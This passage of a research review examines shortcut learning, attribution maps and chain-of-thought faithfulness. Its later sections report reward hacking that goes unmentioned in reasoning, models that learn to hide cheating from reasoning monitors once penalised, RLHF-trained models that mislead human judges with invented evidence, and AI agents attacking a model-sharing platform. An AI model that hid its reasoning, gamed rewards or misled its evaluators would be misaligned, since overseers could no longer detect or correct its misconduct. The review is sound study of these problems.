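Other shortcuts have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for differences in contrast and sharpness between COVID-19 datasets, which can affect every part of an X-ray. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists considered important for COVID-19. The model's results still showed a bias towards its own database. This is consistent with the X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues,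 in which models with better-placed maps were not reliably more accurate on shifted data.

Developers can control some of these properties directly. If they suspect that sharpness reveals the hospital, they can randomly blur or sharpen the training images so that sharpness no longer predicts the label. But they have to suspect sharpness first, and a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the model is using it.

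### Removing faint features with adversarial training

With adversarial training, no one has to name the property. The training discourages a network from using any feature that a small change to the image can reverse, wherever that feature appears. In principle, it could stop the network from using the fine texture while still letting it use the white patch.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that ruling such features out can unavoidably reduce accuracy. In their example, the label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong measurement equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and otherwise equals −*y*. There are also *d* independent weak measurements, each with a mean of η*y* and a variance of 1. If η is 0.03, a single weak measurement is almost useless. But if *d* is 10,000, the average of the weak measurements has a standard deviation of only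 0.01. Its expected value is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.06 moves the weak ones from an average of 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. They now indicate the wrong label more than 99% of the time, although each has changed by far less than its normal variation. Tsipras and colleagues show that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

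δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 95%, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is 95% accurate in both cases, and adversarial training finds a classifier with this accuracy. The conflict comes from how the measurements relate to the label, so more data would not remove it. When training data are scarce, however, the researchers found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

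In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated how much this training reduced accuracy in 186 published models trained between 2018 and 2024. Earlier papers usually reported a robust model's accuracy without giving the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same architecture.

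| Pictures and limit on the attack | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Change in ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, change per pixel | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, change per pixel | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, change per pixel | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

These comparisons use published figures, so differences in training data and settings may account for part of the gap. Only two of the models beat their matched baseline, both by about 0.4 points. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) concludes from a simplified mathematical model that the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features. In real networks, the method's other requirements probably contribute too. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the trade-off, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning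 for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle.

For a hospital, the more serious problem is that adversarial training selects features that are hard to change, whether or not they are reliable elsewhere. It would discourage a model from using a faint sign of disease that works at every hospital, but not from using a large text marker, because a small change to the pixels cannot erase the marker.

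Adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on such markers. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared twenty adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on five sets of test pictures and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on the background and less on the object. They explain this with a simple linear model in which an attacker can change the input by a fixed total amount. A classifier that uses both the object and the background is harder to fool than one that uses only the object, because the attacker has to divide the change between the two. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker does not have to divide the change, and the effect appears only if the background features are larger in scale than those of the object.

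### Comparing data from several hospitals

Data from several hospitals can test more directly whether a feature is stable. Suppose the hidden sign agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another, while the visible sign agrees for 85% at both. If a developer combines equal numbers of patients from each, the hidden sign is right for 77.5% of them. Ordinary training will then favour the visible sign, as long as the model cannot tell the hospitals apart. If it can, it will do better by using the hidden sign at the first hospital and the visible one at the second, for an average of 90%. It is then hard to predict what the model will do at a third hospital.

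*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861, so the network could have gained much of its score by recognising the hospital. At a third site, its AUC dropped to 0.815. Networks trained on only one of the systems scored lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Adding the second system's data seems to have helped, even though it also introduced a shortcut.

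Training data from two sources may not be enough to expose a feature that fails elsewhere. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) trained a model on scans from an American and an Iranian dataset. The model had AUCs of 0.937 and 0.926 on those datasets but 0.475 on a Chinese one. A feature that works on both training datasets but fails on a third can't be told apart from a stable feature using the training data, just as "grue" and "green" fit the same observations before *t*.

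Some methods use the differences between sources explicitly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best for every source. The paper tests this on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with one label for low digits and another for high ones. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three sets. Its colour agrees 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour, and its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test. A model that used only the shape would score 75% on every set, so its accuracy on familiar data would again be 10 points lower than with ordinary training.

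Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of this method can fail even with unlimited data. They changed the example so that the shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agreed 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. Models trained the ordinary way and with the practical version both followed the shape, but the colour still affected how confident they were. The practical version was meant to remove the colour's influence, but it made the model depend on colour more than ordinary training did. When the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the average squared error (halved, by their convention) was 0.18 for the truly stable model, 0.28 after ordinary training and 0.38 with the practical version.

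Better data collection avoids some of these difficulties. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients, so that recognising the hospital does not reveal the diagnosis. They also recommend auditing a model before using it at a new hospital. With labelled data from that hospital, a developer can measure the model's accuracy there and may be able to adapt it instead of ruling out features in advance. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved a model's accuracy on two new sources by training it further on 80 images from each. Even with Grad-CAM maps, they could not tell whether the model had learned signs of disease or shortcuts specific to the new sources.

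## Can a model display human-like attention while relying on something else?

A person who labels the film review "Spielberg film excellent" as positive would mark "excellent" as the reason, but the director's name also predicts the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found that in 10,662 sentences from film reviews, "Spielberg" is associated with positive sentences and "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, with negative ones. Their simple classifier gave "Seagal" more weight than "failure". Language models learn such associations too. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), RoBERTa represents "Spielberg" much as it represents words that express approval.

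Now suppose a classifier has two attention layers. The lower layer copies the name into the third position, so the vector there carries information about both "Spielberg" and "excellent". The top layer puts all its attention on the third position, but the classifier's final step uses only the part of the vector that came from the name.

| Review | Top-layer attention on the three words | Output |
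|---|---|---|
| Spielberg film excellent | 0, 0, 1 | positive |
| Spielberg film awful | 0, 0, 1 | positive |
| Seagal film excellent | 0, 0, 1 | negative |

The attention weights match the human rationale exactly, so an explanation loss on them is zero. Yet changing "excellent" to "awful" does not change the output, while changing the name flips it. More training would not help if the name and the adjective always indicate the same label in the training reviews, because the classification loss would also be low.

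### Changing the map on purpose

A model's attention can fail to show what the model relies on, and researchers first demonstrated this by deliberately training models to behave that way. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to put almost no attention on certain words. One task was to label biographies as male or female, where the labels depended only on pronouns. A recurrent network normally put 97% of its attention on the pronouns and got every biography right. When trained to avoid attending to the pronouns, it put almost no attention on them and still got every biography right. A network that never saw the pronouns reached only 63%, which suggests that the network trained to avoid them was still using them.

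The researchers then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The network had passed the information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer, as in the Spielberg example. When they ran the same test on a simpler network, in which words cannot exchange information, accuracy fell to about 50%. That network had put tiny attention weights on the pronouns and compensated with larger vectors.

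People found the altered maps convincing. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the words that a classifier attended to when it decided whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The classifier used gender. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions, but with altered attention they thought it had influenced none. The study was very small, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

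Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did something similar with image classifiers. They fine-tuned three networks so that their saliency maps highlighted, for example, the edges of every picture, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2 points. To check whether fine-tuning had also changed what the networks relied on, they took one network and disturbed parts of the pictures in the order of importance given by its original map. This harmed the fine-tuned network's predictions almost exactly as much as the original network's. Disturbing parts in the new map's order did less damage than using a random order, so the network still relied on the regions the original map had highlighted.

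In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed pictures in ways people could hardly see, without changing the network. They made the maps from six attribution methods resemble any target they chose, while the output stayed almost constant. They explain this by the network's curvature, which lets the gradient turn sharply between two nearby pictures that get the same output. Smoothing out these turns recovered the original map. The result concerns the fragility of attribution methods, and the study did not train networks on human maps.

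A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps to explain why training can change gradients with so little effect on predictions. Real pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the outputs on real pictures do not determine the gradients in directions that lead out of that part. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal in every real picture. The functions *x*₁, *x*₂ and 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ then give the same output for every real picture, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). All three fit the labels equally well, so an explanation loss can favour the one with the most human-looking gradients without changing any prediction on real pictures.

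### When nobody intends to deceive

All these researchers set out to produce misleading maps. Developers who use an explanation loss want to avoid them, but Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that these developers can get much the same result. They trained a RoBERTa-type language model to classify 6,920 sentences from film reviews, using human rationales as well as labels. They then compared the rationales with the model's maps from six attribution methods, most of which were not used in training.

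It matters which attribution is guided. Top-layer attention is a local method, meaning it covers only one layer. It shows which positions the model draws on in that layer, but not which words the lower layers have mixed into those positions. A global method traces information through all the layers back to the original words. One such method, attention rollout, treats each position's vector as half its own content from the previous layer and half the content it attended to, then multiplies these shares across layers.

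In the Spielberg example, rollout counts the third position as half "excellent" and half "Spielberg". The map is then (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead of (0, 0, 1). The average error per word, which Ferreira and colleagues use as the explanation loss, is 0.33. The model can remove this error only by attending less to the name in the lower layer.

The table gives plausibility scores on held-out sentences from the same source. A score is the percentage chance that the map ranks a word people marked above one they did not, so guessing gives 50. DecompX is a global method that splits each vector into the parts that came from each word and follows them through the whole model. The last two columns show F1, out of 100, on test sentences from the same source and on longer film reviews from another dataset. All figures are averages over 15 training runs.

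| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Usual loss, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Usual loss, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Strict limit, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
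| Strict limit, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Strict limit, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

With the usual explanation loss on top-layer attention, that method's score rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while the DecompX score barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. A developer who looked only at the guided attribution would conclude that the model had learned to use the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues examined the attention weights layer by layer and found that only the top layer had become more plausible. The score for another global method, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, perhaps because its calculation includes the top layer's attention weights.

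An unguided method is useful evidence only if it is reasonably faithful. The researchers checked this on the model trained with labels only, by keeping or deleting the words each method ranked highest and measuring the effect on the prediction. DecompX and ALTI did best, which makes the unchanged DecompX score more convincing than the unchanged rollout score.

Training with the usual loss on rollout hardly changed any of the maps. Developers normally choose λ and the other settings by how well the model classifies, and matching rollout to the rationales makes classification harder. The explanation loss therefore stayed at 0.064, while a model trained only to match the rationales reached 0.032.

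To force a closer match, Ferreira and colleagues minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to its lowest attainable value. For top-layer attention, even this strict limit changed little except the guided attribution. For rollout, it raised the scores of all six methods. The DecompX score rose to 76.9, and the score for a version of DecompX that leaves out the model's final classifier rose from 57.5 to 81.3. These models seemed to rely more on the marked words, but their F1 on the original source fell from 94.4 to 91.1. On all four outside datasets, they scored 1.4 to 2.5 points lower than models trained on labels alone.

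By contrast, models trained with the usual loss on top-layer attention did slightly better on outside data, even though they showed little sign of using the marked words more. Much of the gain came from fewer bad training runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to be the cause. This fits the earlier experiments on questions about photographs, in which HINT improved accuracy just as much with random cues as with human ones.

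The loss of accuracy does not show that relying on human evidence is always harmful. Rationales often leave out useful words, and a strict limit on rollout also discourages the model from using the context of the words that people marked. A looser limit might work better. Ferreira and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and found a gradual trade-off between the two losses. Their study covers one task and one fairly small language model, so the size of the trade-off may differ for other tasks and models.

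### Global methods can also miss something

Rollout uses attention weights but doesn't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose the third position in the Spielberg example puts 2% of its lower-layer attention on the name and 98% on itself. Rollout then gives the name only a 1% share. But if the name's vector is fifty times as large as the others, the name contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1 to what the position takes in, about as much as "excellent" does. The simpler network of Pruthi and colleagues used larger vectors in this way. The models that Ferreira and colleagues trained with a strict limit on rollout mostly did not, since DecompX accounts for vector size and its score rose too.

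A global method can be less faithful than a local one. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested attribution methods on a vision-language model by removing the most important patches of a picture and measuring how quickly the model lost confidence in its answer. Confidence fell more slowly when the patches came from rollout, a global method, than when they came from raw attention weights, a local one, and it fell fastest when they came from a human attention map. A developer should therefore test a global method on the model in question before using it as a guide or a check.

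### Presenting the guided map as the explanation

Some developers show users the same attention map that they trained to look human. The classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) learns to attend to the words that annotators marked, then presents the words with the highest attention as its reasons. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity in the fact that many sets of attention weights can give the same prediction, because a developer can choose a plausible set, which is easy for non-experts to understand and requires no extra computation.

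They trained recurrent networks this way on three datasets. The attention weights became more plausible, and accuracy fell on only one dataset. They present the limited loss of accuracy as an advantage, but given the results of Ferreira and colleagues, it is also a reason for suspicion. If an attention map can change a great deal while the predictions stay the same, the predictions may not have depended much on what the map shows.

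Pani and Yang trained vision-language models to follow human gaze. The models' descriptions improved and their final-layer attention matched gaze more closely, but a closer match in attention does not show that the models came to rely on the regions people looked at.

### Checking with other attribution methods

The simplest precaution is to compute the map with a method that the training did not use. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) did this in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, using the test that Ross and colleagues introduced, in which handwritten digits have grey squares in the corners. They measured how much of the square each map highlighted. Their methods included LIME, which hides random parts of the picture and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

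| | Labels only | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| Square highlighted, input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Square highlighted, Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 46.8% |
| Square highlighted, LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 53.8% |

Penalizing input gradients completely removed the square from the input-gradient map, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that correcting one kind of explanation does not correct the others, and that the guided attribution's score is not a suitable measure of whether the network still uses the shortcut.

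However, the accuracy figures conflict with LIME's result. The squares had random shades in the test pictures, so a network that relied on them should have made more mistakes. With the penalty on input gradients, accuracy was 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without any squares. LIME therefore probably overestimated the network's reliance on the square, or detected an influence too weak to change its answers. The mismatch is even clearer with HINT, which rewards the network for using the digit. HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, although Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before. Disagreement between an unguided map and the guided one is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle which map is right.

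Friedrich and colleagues also recommend training on several attribution methods at once. This lowered most of the scores, though LIME still highlighted 28% of the square with all three of their methods combined. But a method used in training can no longer serve as an independent check.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) avoid this problem in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* by leaving attribution methods out of the training. They train the classifier to give the correct label a higher score when it reads only the marked words than when it reads random words from the same text. They then use LIME and a similar method, SHAP, to check whether the maps have become more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg had objected that pursuing plausibility risks producing convincing but unfaithful explanations. Resck and colleagues reply that they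 change only the classifier, not the explanation method.

The gains were small. On hate speech, a compact language model's plausibility score under LIME rose by 1.1 points and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The words LIME picked out became more sufficient for the prediction but slightly less necessary. The researchers trained only the final layer in these experiments, which limited how much the model could change.

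### Changing the input

Researchers can check more directly by changing the evidence and seeing whether the output changes. This needs no attribution method, so they can also use it on written reasoning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) applied it to pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. In training, a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture was paired with particular kinds of clothing. In the main test, these shortcuts were paired with clothing at random. They also tested the networks on the clothes alone and on the shortcut alone, to compare how well each could support an answer.

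Training the maps to fall on the clothes increased the share of the map there by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything except the clothes removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the clothes. It helped more with the square and the background than with the tint, which also covers the clothes. Both accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts. Ying and colleagues had earlier found that plausibility is a poor guide to accuracy when the explanation is unfaithful, and here a more plausible map was not reliably more faithful.

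Some evidence is more favourable to guided maps. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of network so that their Grad-CAM maps fell inside outlines of the objects. They report that faithfulness, measured by removing and restoring pixels, improved by more than 35% over recent methods that take their target regions from another model, and that accuracy was similar or better.

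But a faithfulness score can rise either because the network has started to use the object or because it used the object all along and training improved only its map. To tell these cases apart, researchers can use the method of Heo and colleagues and remove the same pixels, in the same order, from the pictures given to the network before and after training. If performance drops equally in both tests, the training has probably changed only the map.

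*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses three checks for medical images. It compares each map's overlap with the correct region to its overlap with shifted and randomly placed regions, scores the map against radiologists' outlines, and covers 256 image patches one at a time to see which affect the output. Every vision-language model in the study failed at least one check, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. A map can pass one check and fail another, so it makes sense to use more than one.

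### What these checks miss

Attribution methods often share weaknesses, so a method that was not used to guide training does not always provide an independent check. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to produce misleading maps under a method that passes the output score back through the layers. The maps were misleading for 83% of pictures under that method, 81% under a simple gradient method and 42% under Grad-CAM. When the researchers targeted Grad-CAM instead, the maps were misleading for 97% of pictures under Grad-CAM and less than 1% under the other two. Agreement between methods is more convincing when they work in different ways, for example when one uses gradients and another deletes parts of the input.

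Changing one thing at a time can miss evidence the model uses if other evidence is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if either the name or the adjective is positive. For "Spielberg film excellent", changing only "excellent" to "awful" or only "Spielberg" to "Seagal" has no effect, so each word seems irrelevant. Changing both flips the output. The number of combinations grows too quickly with the length of the text for researchers to try them all.

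Altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. A black square over one lung in a chest X-ray may disrupt a network's output simply because the image looks strange. In the example with two identical pixels, changing only one reveals a difference between the three functions that never matters for real pictures. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Seagal" is a fairer test because the result is still an ordinary review. Realistic replacements are harder to make for images.

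Finally, someone has to think of the right change to test. In a three-word review, the name is an obvious choice, but a real shortcut may be harder to guess, such as a faint texture or a combination of common words. Testing on data from a new source can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, if the shortcut fails there.

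## What happens when written reasoning is trained to look right to people?

Checking an attention map by changing the input requires someone to guess which part to change. Language models seem to offer a way around this, because their written reasoning may reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test. Developers now use other AI systems to check this chain of thought for signs of cheating or harmful plans. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that this kind of monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

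People can find a chain of thought convincing whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer, and the same is true of an attribution map. But researchers compute an attribution map separately, so deleting it would not change the answer. A language model can use its chain of thought as working memory, because each token it writes can depend on all the earlier ones. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the addition and the model answers 1,702, the written number was part of the calculation. For 4 × 6, the model can answer 24 straight away, so any working it shows may have had no effect.

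Davies and Bearman list three ways readable reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not reflect that computation. It may encode information in its word choice that a reader would not notice. No single test detects all of these. Researchers can add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, alter or delete steps to see whether the answer depends on them, or reword the text to see whether the exact wording matters.

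In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that the models could still reach the correct answer, so they did not always need the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70–85% of the way through the chain. One possible reason is that the answer is often already in the text by then.

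### What models leave out

Written reasoning can be misleading even when nobody has trained it to please a reader. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choices. Of 426 explanations for answers influenced by such biases, only one mentioned the bias. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment similarly never gave position as their reason.

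In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that, unlike those earlier ones, had been specially trained in reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rate varied with the kind of hint and was often below 20%.

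The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that gave a high reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it.

Planted hints are artificial, and failing to mention one does not make the rest of the reasoning false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions. In one test, models answered whether X is larger than Y, and then whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument each time, has probably not reached both answers by the reasoning it wrote. Models that reason at length did better than others but still produced some unfaithful reasoning. The test detects only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction,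 so a low rate of contradictions does not mean the remaining reasoning is faithful.

Results for newer models vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. These rates can't be compared directly with the 25% and 39% from 2025, because the score depends on the mix of models, hints and questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly notes that earlier research, which found reasoning models much more faithful than other models, had tested only one kind of hint.

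Rewarding only correct answers does not reliably make reasoning faithful. Chen and colleagues found that faithfulness improved at first under this training but then levelled off. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which the training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Rewarding only the answer does not encourage a model to keep text that doesn't help it reach the answer, or to mention a cue that helped.

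The best protection may be that some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing. On those tasks, its text has to contain something it uses, although a reader may not be able to tell what. This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that it could do many more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

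There is also evidence that models' explanations are useful despite these failures. Davies and Bearman cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models and found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other language models predict its behaviour. Explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit the one influence that matters in a particular case.

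### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. The penalty was intended to discourage shortcuts, but it also applied to the written reasoning, so the model could avoid part of it by no longer writing about the shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

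During training, words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

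To see how misleading the reasoning had become, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start of training and the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking.

| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking would have increased by about a quarter, and unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. But counting only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would show a fall of about 10%, and counting hacking-related words would show a fall of 61%.

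Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the process that assigned rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking itself, since models often get better at exploiting rewards as training continues. The percentages also come from a single small run and may not apply to larger models.

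OpenAI had found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. When its reasoning wasn't penalised, the model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. A little of this training had some benefits, but after more of it, the model still cheated often and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

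Ferreira and colleagues found something comparable in text classifiers, where training on top-layer attention changed that layer's map but had little effect on what the model relied on. The consequences are worse for written reasoning that developers use to detect misconduct. If a chain of thought no longer mentions cheating, developers lose the evidence that would have led them to investigate, whereas an attention map that falsely highlights "excellent" gives a wrong explanation of one review.

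Developers also measure whether models can change their reasoning when told to. Davies and Bearman think a model probably needs this ability to hide its reasoning deliberately, but they point out that a model may have the ability without using it. OpenAI found the ability substantially greater in GPT-6 Astra than in two of its earlier models. Google found it no greater in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for the length of the reasoning. Google's result is only mildly reassuring because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test did not exist yet.

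### When people reward what convinces them

A penalty on particular content is not the only way to make a model's explanations less reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to get high predicted scores. Suppose the model gives a correct answer a proportion *q* of the time, and people approve correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The approval rate is then

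*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*).

If a model answers half of its questions correctly, and people approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 60% of its answers overall. Raising the model's accuracy to 60% increases overall approval to 64%. If accuracy instead stays at 50% but the wrong answers become convincing enough that people approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70%. Training on approval rewards both changes and favours whichever is easier to learn.

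Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. They trained one version of the question-answering model using predictions of people's judgements on this task, and another using predictions of people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

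The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Judging errors, before | Judging errors, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
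| Questions, judgements on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, people made more errors after training than they would have by guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

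Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, for example by making up statistics. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

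However, part of this result may come from flaws in the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. The question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which usually did not contain the answer. The model that predicted people's judgements did not receive the passage. Neither model could usually identify the correct answer, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

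Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and repeated the training based on general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer model and its reasoning but again left out part of the passage. Accuracy was much lower than with the full passage, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also made a difference. They did not rerun the other two kinds of training or repeat the tests with people.

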